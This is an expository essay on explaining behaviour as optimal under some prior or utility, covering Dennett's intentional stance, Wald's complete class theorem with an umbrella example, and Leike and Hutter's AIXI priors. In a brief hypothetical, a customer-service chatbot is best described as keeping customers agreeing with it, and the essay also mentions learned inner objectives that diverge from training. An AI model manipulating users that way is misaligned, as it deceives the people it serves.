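# Explaining any behaviour as optimal under some prior or utility

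## What it means to explain behaviour as optimal

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often explain a system's behaviour by naming something it maximizes. An economist describes a shopper as maximizing utility, a psychologist describes vision as the best guess an observer could make from noisy evidence, and an AI researcher describes a trained neural network as pursuing some objective. Each rationalizes the behaviour, in the technical sense of specifying a goal or set of beliefs under which that behaviour is the best the system could do.

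Nobody observes goals and beliefs directly, though, so whoever offers the explanation also gets to choose them. Suppose an engineer watches a trained network steer a robot to a charging station a thousand times and reports that the network maximizes battery charge. A critic answers that anything maximizes something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* shows how: every object in the universe, even a dead robot in a corner, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to all others. Yet the same piece argues that when it is a good idea to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever does the modelling. So the engineer's explanation can be useful even if the critic is right.

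This dispute matters to a well-known argument about AI risk. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the argument that anyone who cares about anything does best by assigning consistent numbers to outcomes and maximizing the expected sum. Advanced AI systems would then pursue goals very competently, and a mismatch between their goals and ours would be a serious risk. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, given some utility function.

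### Policies, rewards and beliefs

A policy is a rule that says what a system does, or with what probability, in each situation it can meet. For example, "at a junction, turn left nine times in ten" is part of a policy. The environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, T, r, γ). *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which a language model moves around a grid, which makes the symbols easy to interpret.

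S is the set of states, here the squares of the grid. A is the set of actions: up, down, left and right. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; in this grid a move into an open square always succeeds and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward function r attaches a number to each state, action or transition, say 1 for the step onto the goal square and 0 for everything else. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. A policy in this notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

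r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the goal on its third step gives a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81, so it is better than a route that takes five steps, which gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Utility is not the same as money. The textbook chapter *Utility and Rational Decision-Making* describes a bet with an expected payoff of $50,000 that most people would turn down because they might lose $200,000. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If losing the bet has utility −10, winning has utility +4 and the chances are even, the expected utility is −3, so refusing, which has utility 0, is better.

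Beliefs matter when the agent cannot observe the state of the world. Suppose a night guard hears a smoke detector. The guard's prior is the probability of each state before any observation, such as a 1% chance of fire. The likelihood is the probability of the observation in each state. Here, the detector sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.05 if there is none. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, which gives a 15% chance of fire after the alarm. A loss function assigns a number to how bad each action is in each state, so it works like utility with the sign reversed. If staying in a fire has a loss of 1,000 and leaving when there is no fire has a loss of 10, the expected loss is about 154 for staying and 8.5 for leaving. Leaving is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning it minimizes expected loss under the stated prior and likelihood.

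On these numbers, staying in the chair is a bad mistake. But it would be optimal if the guard's prior were one fire in 10,000, with an expected loss of about 1.8 against 10 for getting up. It would also be optimal if the prior stayed at 1% but the loss from a fire were only 50, with an expected loss of 7.7 against 8.5. Someone who sees only that the guard stays in the chair cannot tell whether the guard thinks fires are very rare, does not much care about them, or reasons badly.

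### Four claims inside "it maximizes X"

A person who says that a system maximizes X may be making any of four claims:

1. Existence: some goal or belief makes the observed behaviour optimal.
2. Refutability: the system could have behaved in some way that no permitted goal or belief would have made optimal.
3. Identification: the data leave only one candidate, or several that are equivalent for the purpose at hand.
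4. Prediction: the chosen candidate forecasts behaviour in situations that played no part in choosing it.

There are two easy ways to find a goal or belief that makes any behaviour optimal, but both produce degenerate rationalizations. One is to copy the behaviour into the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the extreme case, which is to ascribe to a system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. The other is to pick a goal that the behaviour cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good, so even aimless wandering is an optimal search.

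Whether behaviour can refute an explanation of it as optimal depends on which goals and beliefs the explainer allows before observing it. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that every utility function defines a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences fit no utility function. For example, no utility function fits someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, because the utility of tea would have to be higher than itself. This refutation holds only if somebody fixed the list of outcomes in advance. Otherwise, the explainer can remove the cycle by treating "tea when coffee was on offer" and "tea when water was on offer" as different outcomes.

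Failing to identify a unique reward is sometimes harmless. Doubling every reward in the grid changes no optimal policy, so nobody needs to know which of the two versions is "the" reward. But the failure matters a great deal when the candidate goals imply different behaviour in a new setting. If every charging station in the engineer's laboratory is red, then "reach a charger" and "reach something red" fit all thousand runs equally well, but they imply different behaviour in a house with a red sofa. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem when they ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They find no general way to decide how specific the goal should be.

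How well an explanation predicts behaviour is partly independent of whether it is unique or consistent with past choices. Two rival goals may lead to the same predictions in every situation of interest, so we can predict behaviour without identifying a unique goal. A utility function may also pass every consistency check on past choices and still predict new ones badly. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework determines which attributions are permissible, but not which are better or more natural. They suspect that the attribution that simply copies the behaviour will rarely, if ever, be fruitful.

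The four claims need separate evidence in every case that follows. Two of the best-known results in this area concern existence. One is the complete class theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, a decision rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for some prior. The other is the observation that every policy is optimal for some reward. How much refutability, identification or prediction these results provide is a separate question.

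### Marr and the "why"

It is easy to show that a behaviour is optimal under some prior or utility, but scientists still use optimality in their explanations, and the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave an influential reason why. He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires three levels: the computational level, which covers what the device computes and why; the algorithm and representations it uses; and the physical hardware. His example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition because addition is the only operation that satisfies certain rules shoppers find obviously right: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase.

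The argument has force because nobody derived the rules by watching cash registers. Shagrir and Bechtel stress this point in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* and illustrate it with stereo vision, where the brain must match spots in the left eye's image with spots in the right eye's. Four spots in each image allow 16 pairings, of which only 4 are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing in which each spot has at most one partner and the offset between partners changes smoothly across almost all of the image. This works because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and matter mostly forms objects with smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, the same computation would not produce reliable matches. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, the "why" does not even require the computation to be optimal, and a rule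 of thumb is enough if it is grounded in facts about the environment.

An explanation loses that grounding when the theorist can choose the goals and beliefs freely. Suppose the register had multiplied prices instead. A theorist who could pick the rules afterwards could find some that make multiplication the right answer, and the explanation would read just as smoothly. Its only support would be the behaviour it was meant to explain.

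Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that their models of the mind are unfalsifiable. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that this criticism confuses the Bayesian framework with particular models. They argued that the framework, like the germ theory of disease, is a tool for generating hypotheses and cannot be refuted directly, although a particular model with a specified prior can be. They added that optimal behaviour is undefined until somebody specifies the problem, so a Bayesian model is a set of claims about the problem people are solving. Bowers and Davis (2012) responded that another set of priors and likelihoods would quite likely fit the same data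 just as well.

Both sides seem to be right about different models. Griffiths and colleagues are most convincing when they cite work whose priors came from a source other than the behaviour being explained. One study they describe collected real-world distributions of various quantities and used them to predict people's guesses. Another model bases its prior for each word on how often the word occurs in text, and so explains why common words are easier to recognize. A prior that a modeller adjusts until the model fits the data has no such independent support, and *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* reports that some published fits depend on unprincipled choices made after the fact.

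The same problem arises with language models. Some researchers try to explain human language processing using a model's surprisal values, which measure how improbable each word is under the model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that choosing the model whose values best fit human data selects one particular implementation but doesn't explain what people compute and why.

### Should and does

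"The network maximizes X" can be either a standard for what the network should do given its task or a factual claim about what it does.

The standard for optimal behaviour is unusually easy to find for a trained AI system, because people wrote down its training objective, whereas researchers who study the brain have nothing comparable. In the basic training of a language model, the objective is to predict the next piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting analysis at Marr's computational level from the training objective and using the ideal solution as a benchmark. Ku and colleagues find this benchmark useful even when the system only roughly approximates it, because departures from the ideal point to behaviour that needs explaining at another level.

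Those same departures count against the factual reading, and there are general reasons to expect them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that because a network's capacity, data and computing time are limited, a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, however well its designers specified it. A model may also pursue a different objective if it comes to carry out an optimization of its own, for instance by planning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the objective of that inner search has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

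*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction given in deployment, and the objective that describes what the deployed system does. For example, a customer-service chatbot's training might reward replies that human raters liked, and its operator might instruct it to resolve complaints, but the best short description of its behaviour might be that it keeps customers agreeing with it. Only evidence about the chatbot's behaviour can support that description.

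Even a true description of this kind does not identify the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of smell. People have about 1,000 kinds of olfactory receptor, and exact inference over arbitrary patterns of their activity is computationally intractable. If human judgements of odour nonetheless came close to the optimum, people would have to be using some approximation.

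### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way to predict what an object will do from what it should do, which he calls the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, works out what such an agent ought to do, and predicts that it will do that. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from the assumption that a thing will work as designed (the design stance), as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess program, for example, because a typical position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. An observer who assumes that the program is trying to win can ignore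 the rest without knowing any of its code.

Dennett anticipated the critic's objection. He conceded that the lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He disqualified it because the stance gave the audience no new predictive power. Everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Of the four claims, only existence holds for the lectern.

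Dennett held that anyone may choose whether to treat a system as having goals, but that how well this stance then predicts its behaviour is an objective matter. He allowed that two rival interpretations of one person might predict about equally well, though he thought this possibility negligible in practice for human beings. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. The two views are closer than they look, because an observer can test that fit once the model is specified. The larger disagreement is over whether a system has beliefs just because the stance predicts it well. Dennett said it does, "in the fullest sense of the word". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) classes him with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist, for whom having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that those states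 would make rational. McGregor and colleagues stay agnostic and speak only of systems that act as if they were agents, which is all that the four claims require.

Dennett also thought that a system's beliefs become easier to identify as it gains more connections to the world. We can attribute hardly any definite beliefs to a simple thermostat, since the same device with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, until in practice only one did. Language models are far more complicated than thermostats, but in a plain chat they have few connections to the world. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is particularly hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to these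 models in simple conversational settings, and they think the answer may be underdetermined for current models.

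## The complete class theorem in a two-state weather problem

An observer can make the night guard who stays in the chair look rational by changing either the prior or the loss. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, shows how much behaviour an observer can explain as rational by changing the prior while the possible states, the likelihood and the loss stay fixed.

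Suppose a commuter looks at the morning sky and then decides whether to take an umbrella. The day will be either wet or dry. Clouds appear with probability 0.8 if the day will be wet and 0.3 if it will be dry. The loss is 10 for going without an umbrella on a wet day, 2 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise.

The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss in that state. Under the rule "carry if cloudy", the commuter gets soaked on a wet day only if the morning was clear, which has probability 0.2, so the risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2. On a dry day the commuter carries the umbrella for nothing if the morning was cloudy, so the risk is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The same arithmetic gives the risks of all four rules that leave nothing to chance:

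| Rule | Risk if wet | Risk if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 2 |
| Never carry | 10 | 0 |
| Carry if cloudy | 2 | 0.6 |
| Carry if clear | 8 | 1.4 |

Carry-if-cloudy dominates carry-if-clear because it has a lower risk in both states. The other three rules are admissible because no rule dominates any of them.

If the commuter's prior probability of a wet day is p, the expected loss of a rule is p times its wet risk plus (1 − p) times its dry risk. The expected loss is 10p for never-carry, 0.6 + 1.4p for carry-if-cloudy, 2 − 2p for always-carry and 1.4 + 6.6p for carry-if-clear. Never-carry is best when p is below about 0.07, carry-if-cloudy is best from there to about 0.41, and always-carry is best above that. The expected loss of carry-if-clear is at least 0.8 higher than that of carry-if-cloudy for every p, so carry-if-clear is not Bayes-optimal under any prior.

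With these losses, an umbrella is worth carrying when the probability of a wet day exceeds one in six. By Bayes' rule, seeing clouds raises that probability and seeing a clear sky lowers it. So if a commuter's prior makes an umbrella worth carrying under a clear sky, it must also make one worth carrying under clouds.

### The theorem and its proof

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state that in problems with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior. They also state that in these problems, every rule that is Bayes-optimal under a prior giving each state a positive probability is admissible. The theorem is named after the complete class, a set of rules such that each rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. In a finite problem like the umbrella one, the Bayes-optimal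 rules form a complete class, so a commuter loses nothing by considering only those rules.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. The version proved in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) requires the set of states to be compact. For a set of numbers, this means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints, like all temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees. The risk of every rule must also vary continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risks must include its lower boundary.

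The finite case has a short geometric proof, which two states are enough to illustrate. We can plot each rule as a point, with its wet risk on the horizontal axis and its dry risk on the vertical axis. The commuter can also choose between two rules by tossing a biased coin, and adjusting the bias achieves any point on the line segment between them. The achievable points therefore fill a four-sided figure whose corners are the four rules in the table. This figure is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

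1. Pick an admissible rule and call its point r. Every point that is at least as good as r in both states lies in the quadrant below and to the left of r.
2. Apart from r itself, no achievable point lies in that quadrant, because a rule at such a point would dominate the chosen one.
3. The quadrant and the four-sided figure are both convex and meet only at r, so a straight line through r separates them. Write the line as w × (wet risk) + d × (dry risk) = c, with the achievable points on the side where the left-hand side is at least c.
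4. Neither w nor d can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit to the left and downwards and would otherwise cross the line.
5. Divide w and d by their sum. The results are two non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is to say a prior. Under that prior, no achievable rule has a lower expected loss than the chosen one.

The slope of the separating line is −p/(1 − p), so the slope gives the prior. The edge of the figure from always-carry to carry-if-cloudy has slope −0.7, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.41. The edge from carry-if-cloudy to never-carry has slope −0.075, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.07. The best rule changed at these two priors. Separating lines with slopes in between touch the figure only at the carry-if-cloudy corner, so that rule is optimal for every prior between about 0.07 and 0.41. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the same proof for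 any finite number of states, with a hyperplane in place of the line.

The proof depends on letting the agent toss coins. The AI researcher Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, gives an example with two worlds and four actions, one of which all the others dominate. Of the other three, a safe action is worth 2 in both worlds, and two risky actions are each worth 10 in one world and 1 in the other, with the worlds reversed between them. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, but no prior makes the safe action optimal, because under any prior at least one risky action has an expected value of 5.5 or more. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky actions gives an expected value of 5.5 in each world. This dominates the safe action, so the example does not contradict the theorem once coin tosses are allowed.

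### What a fixed loss and likelihood exclude

The theorem excludes far more than one umbrella rule in four. A commuter's policy can be described by two numbers, the probability of carrying an umbrella under clouds and the probability of carrying one under a clear sky. A policy is admissible only if the first number is 1 or the second is 0. Otherwise, the commuter could carry slightly less often on clear mornings and slightly more often on cloudy ones, and do better in both states. The excluded policies include some that seem sensible, such as taking an umbrella on 90% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. That policy has risks of 2.6 and 0.68, and carry-if-cloudy has a lower risk in both states.

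So behaviour could refute this explanation. If the commuter's policy is stable, a cloudy morning without the umbrella and a clear morning with it are enough. Most people who saw this would guess that the commuter had checked a forecast, and they might well be right. But accepting that guess means giving up the assumed likelihood, which made the refutation possible.

The theorem excludes some rules that look reasonable. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin from the frequency of heads so far. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. After three heads in three tosses, the forecast is 100% heads, and a tail would then give an infinite loss. Adding half a head and half a tail to the record before dividing gives 87.5% instead, and the loss is always finite. The adjusted rule dominates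 the simple frequency for every true bias strictly between 0 and 1, and is Bayes-optimal under a known prior. This exclusion also depends on the loss function, because a bounded loss would remove the infinite penalty.

Admissibility is still a weak standard. Never-carry is admissible even in a city where it rains four days in five, because no other rule matches it on dry days. Van Rooyen (2025) observes in *On Experiments* that, for someone who minimizes expected loss, choosing a prior is equivalent to choosing an admissible action. The theorem does not determine which prior or action to choose.

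### Admissible and Bayes-optimal are different properties

A Bayes-optimal option can be dominated when the prior gives some state a probability of zero. Suppose the commuter can also leave the umbrella at home and wear suede shoes, with a loss of 15 on a wet day and zero on a dry day. If the commuter is certain that the day will be dry, this option is Bayes-optimal because its expected loss is zero. But never-carry dominates it, because its loss is only 10 on a wet day and the same on a dry day.

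The opposite problem is that some admissible rules are optimal only under a prior of this kind. Demski originally stated that a rule is admissible if and only if it is optimal under a prior that rules nothing out. A commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample in which a player names a probability of heads and is penalized by the square of the error. Always naming zero is admissible, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But a player who gives heads any chance should name a number above zero. Demski accepted the correction and edited the post.

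The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many possible states. Suppose someone measures a quantity once, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and reports the reading x as the estimate. Under squared error this rule is admissible, but Duanmu and Roy point out that it is not Bayes-optimal under any prior. A normal prior centred on zero with variance K gives the estimate x × K/(K + 1), which is half the reading for K = 1 and 99% of it for K = 99. The estimates approach x as K grows but never reach it. An estimate of exactly x would require a prior spread evenly over the whole number line, and no probability distribution is spread that way. Statisticians therefore extend the theorem to include limits of Bayes-optimal rules.

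This extension includes some inadmissible rules. With three or more quantities to estimate at once, reporting the readings is still a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but it is no longer admissible. As Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi explain, the James–Stein estimator, which multiplies all the readings by a common factor that depends on their overall size, has a lower total squared error. Other rules dominate the James–Stein estimator in turn. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link between admissibility and Bayes optimality without compactness or continuity conditions. Roughly, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every state a positive weight, though some weights may be infinitely small.

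Van Rooyen argues that studying only finite sets is defensible in computer science, since a digital computer has finitely many states. That would avoid the difficulties with limits, though the observer can still have considerable freedom in a finite problem.

### Freeing the likelihood or the loss

No prior made carry-if-clear optimal while the likelihood and the loss were fixed. An observer who may change either one can easily make it optimal.

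If the commuter believes that clouds appear with probability 0.3 on wet days and 0.8 on dry ones, carry-if-clear has risks of 3 and 0.4 and is optimal for any prior probability of wet between about 0.05 and 0.35. Alternatively, the commuter may have the original likelihood but a different loss. Perhaps the commuter loves walking in the rain and uses the umbrella as a parasol, so that the loss is 10 for carrying it in the wet and 2 for going without it in the dry. Carry-if-clear then has risks of 2 and 0.6, the same as carry-if-cloudy had under the original loss.

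This matters because the theorem is often stated more loosely. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes it to suggest that for any behaviour, including pathological behaviour, some prior belief makes it Bayes-optimal. *Computational psychiatry* says that for any pair of behaviour and reward function, some priors make the behaviour Bayes-optimal. If "prior" has its usual meaning and the likelihood is fixed, carry-if-clear is a counterexample to the second claim. It is also a counterexample to the first, unless the loss can be chosen freely.

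A defender could reply that "prior" covers everything the agent believes, including how observations relate to states. Some prior in this broader sense does make carry-if-clear optimal, but the claim about pairs is still false. Suppose the commuter carries a broken umbrella every day, for a loss of 11 in the wet and 1 in the dry. Going without it gives losses of 10 and 0. Carrying it adds 1 to the loss in either state, so no belief about the weather or the clouds makes it worth carrying.

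*Observing the Observer (I)* states the theorem more carefully: any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one combination of prior and loss function. It adds that the combination is not unique. In the umbrella problem, only the product of the odds of rain and the loss from getting wet affects the ranking of the rules, so a commuter who puts the chance of rain at 20% and the loss at 10 will behave the same way as one who puts them at 11% and 20, whatever the sky looks like. *What is value* uses this freedom to replace loss functions with prior beliefs that produce the same behaviour. That may be harmless for prediction, but, as with the night guard, we cannot separate beliefs from desires using the behaviour alone.

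*Computational psychiatry* concludes from the theorem that a patient can be fully characterized by her prior beliefs, but acknowledges that the theorem could be read as permitting just-so stories. The conclusion is too strong unless those beliefs include the likelihood. Even if they do, the theorem gives no reason to think that behaviour will reveal them. An experimenter would need separate evidence of what the patient wants and of how she thinks the signals in the task relate to its hidden states.

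Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, apply the theorem to neural networks. They write that any network minimizing a cost function can be viewed as performing approximate Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. They acknowledge that the theorem does not specify the form of the network's generative model (its prior and likelihood combined), so they derive one for a particular class of two-layer recurrent networks, under explicit assumptions about how the neurons and their connections change. The informative claims about those networks come from this derivation, since the theorem alone leaves the beliefs almost entirely open.

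### A foundation for decision theory?

Demski sees the complete class theorem as a better justification for Bayesian decision theory than the usual Dutch book and money-pump arguments. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Money-pump arguments show that someone with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. Both derive rules for real decisions from hypothetical games in which somebody exploits the agent, and Demski thinks a consequentialist, who judges decisions by their results, has no reason to accept this step. The complete class theorem instead shows how somebody could help the agent. A friend can offer the carry-if-clear commuter a rule that does better in both wet and dry weather, without knowing which it will be.

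In the comments, jessicata objected that the theorem shows only that an admissible choice can be rationalized as maximizing a weighted sum, not that the agent made the choice that way. Nash bargaining, a procedure for dividing the gains from a deal, illustrates the difference. Its outcome always maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but an observer can find the weights only after the bargaining is over. Demski replied that he basically agreed. The objection seems right to me as a claim about mechanism, because a commuter who copies a sensible neighbour may follow carry-if-cloudy perfectly without having any probability of rain in mind.

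The friend's advice also depends on a shared likelihood. A commuter who believes that clouds are a sign of dry weather would reject it, and would be right to, given that belief. Demski wants to avoid assuming any likelihood, because a foundation for probabilistic reasoning should not presuppose probabilistic beliefs. *Complete Class* therefore makes the observation part of the world. A cold day on which a thermometer might err becomes two cold worlds, one in which the thermometer is right and one in which it is wrong.

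In the umbrella problem, this step turns two states into four: wet and cloudy, wet and clear, dry and cloudy, dry and clear. Carry-if-clear is now admissible, because it is the only rule that has zero loss in both the wet and clear state and the dry and cloudy state, so no other rule can dominate it. A prior that gives those two states 40% each, wet and cloudy 5%, and dry and clear 15% makes it Bayes-optimal. Every other umbrella policy also becomes admissible, including the random ones, because any change that lowers the loss in one state raises it in another. The two mornings that earlier refuted the Bayesian explanation are therefore now consistent with it.

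The theorem's conclusion seems weak when there are many possible worlds, mainly because the observer can treat each combination of a world and an observation as its own world. The observer can then choose the agent's belief after each observation separately, picking whichever makes the agent's response look best. Four worlds are enough to do this in the umbrella problem. Similarly, when the possible worlds are all the computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. The theorem still excludes options that do worse than another option in every world, such as the broken umbrella.

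To exclude carry-if-clear again, the observer must restrict the prior over the four worlds, for instance by requiring clouds to be more common on wet days than on dry ones. This restates the original likelihood as a condition on the prior. Weather records could support the restriction as a fact about the climate, but they would not show whether the commuter believes it.

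## AIXI and other agents whose beliefs are left free

In the umbrella example, four possible worlds were enough to make every policy Bayes-optimal under some prior. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has a prior over the infinitely many worlds that a computer program could simulate. This prior depends on the choice of programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI do almost anything.

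At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know which environment it is in, so it gives each one a weight that falls with the length of the shortest program that simulates it. If that program is 20 bits long, the weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Averaging the environments' predictions with these weights gives a single mixture, written ξ:

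ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions)

Here ν ranges over all the environments and w(ν) is the weight of each. AIXI takes whichever action maximizes expected discounted reward under ξ, given everything that has happened so far. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though some may collect more reward in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

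The length of the shortest program depends on the language. One language might have a single command for an environment that takes thousands of lines in another. The theory allows any language that can express every program, because such a language gives every computable environment some positive weight.

AIXI always maximizes reward, but the environment determines which actions bring reward, so a prior over environments is also a prior over what is worth doing. In the umbrella problem, the observer could change the commuter's prior without changing the losses. Changing AIXI's prior can change both its beliefs about the world and which outcomes it expects to be rewarded.

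### The dogmatic prior

Suppose AIXI can play either of two slot machines at each step. The left one pays 0.3 on average and the right one pays 0.8. Leike and Hutter's construction can make AIXI play the left machine every time.

Let π be the policy "always play left". The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior combines the two:

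ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Because ξ is still part of the mixture, every computable environment keeps some weight, and ξ′ is as legitimate a prior as ξ was. (The theory allows weights that add up to less than 1.)

While the agent plays left, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards, so the rescaled weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.1, that is about 91% and 9%. Playing right is therefore worth at most about 0.09, even if ξ predicts the maximum reward forever afterwards. Playing left is worth whatever ξ predicts, because ν predicts the same. If ξ predicts more than 0.1 for playing left, left is the only optimal choice, and the agent never finds out that the right machine gives 0.8.

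The theorem holds for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε above zero. There is then a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward of π under ξ is greater than ε. If the left machine stopped paying, that expected reward would eventually fall to ε or below. The agent might then try the right machine, since it would have little to lose.

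This condition rules out less behaviour than it seems to, because an observer can choose ε after seeing how little reward the agent accepted. If the agent cares only about its first m steps, there are finitely many possible histories, and π has a positive expected reward after each of them, so some ε is smaller than all of these rewards. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is an AIXI, because some universal prior makes it the only optimal policy. With an infinite lifetime, for any computable policy there is an AIXI whose total discounted reward is as close as we like to the policy's own in every environment. A single run of behaviour is always finite, so it can't refute the claim that a system is an AIXI with some universal prior.

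*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal action. Such a prior can make an agent do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. It averages 0.33 per step, while random guessing would average 0.5.

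The result also affects the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. If the test uses a different prior, an AIXI can score close to the minimum, and under some priors a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

### Indifference and Pareto optimality

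The dogmatic prior is a degenerate rationalization because it encodes the behaviour in the belief. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is also degenerate, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. In the language behind this prior, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the interpreter swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so whichever action the agent takes, the simulated world receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Learning one of the bits gives no information about the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so all policies are optimal, including random ones. An agent with a longer lifetime would need a different language.

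One might try to avoid priors altogether by asking only that a policy be Pareto optimal, which is admissibility with environments in place of states. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too:

1. Suppose a rival policy appears to dominate π. It must earn more than π in some environment, so there is some history after which the two policies act differently.
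2. Build an environment that reproduces this history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other.
3. The rival earns less than π in this environment, so it does not dominate π.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to random policies by rewarding an action that π takes with higher probability than the rival policy does. The constructed environment needs only finitely many states, so excluding more complicated environments would not avoid the result. Even carrying the broken umbrella is Pareto optimal here, because some computable environment rewards it.

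### Why prediction is different

Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction on which AIXI builds, uses the same kind of prior to predict a sequence of symbols without acting on anything. Its predictions also depend on the choice of language, but only to a limited extent, because a program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) explains that, with a translator of L bits, the predictor gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that a predictor using the other language gives it. If we score predictions by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, the first predictor's total loss exceeds the second's by at most L bits, however long the sequence is. A 1,000-bit translator adds at most 1,000 bits of loss, which is negligible over a billion symbols.

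Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the slot-machine player's estimate for the left machine will approach 0.3, but the player may never test its belief about the right machine. If AIXI cares only about the next reward in a prediction task, it predicts well, because no threat about later rewards can deter it.

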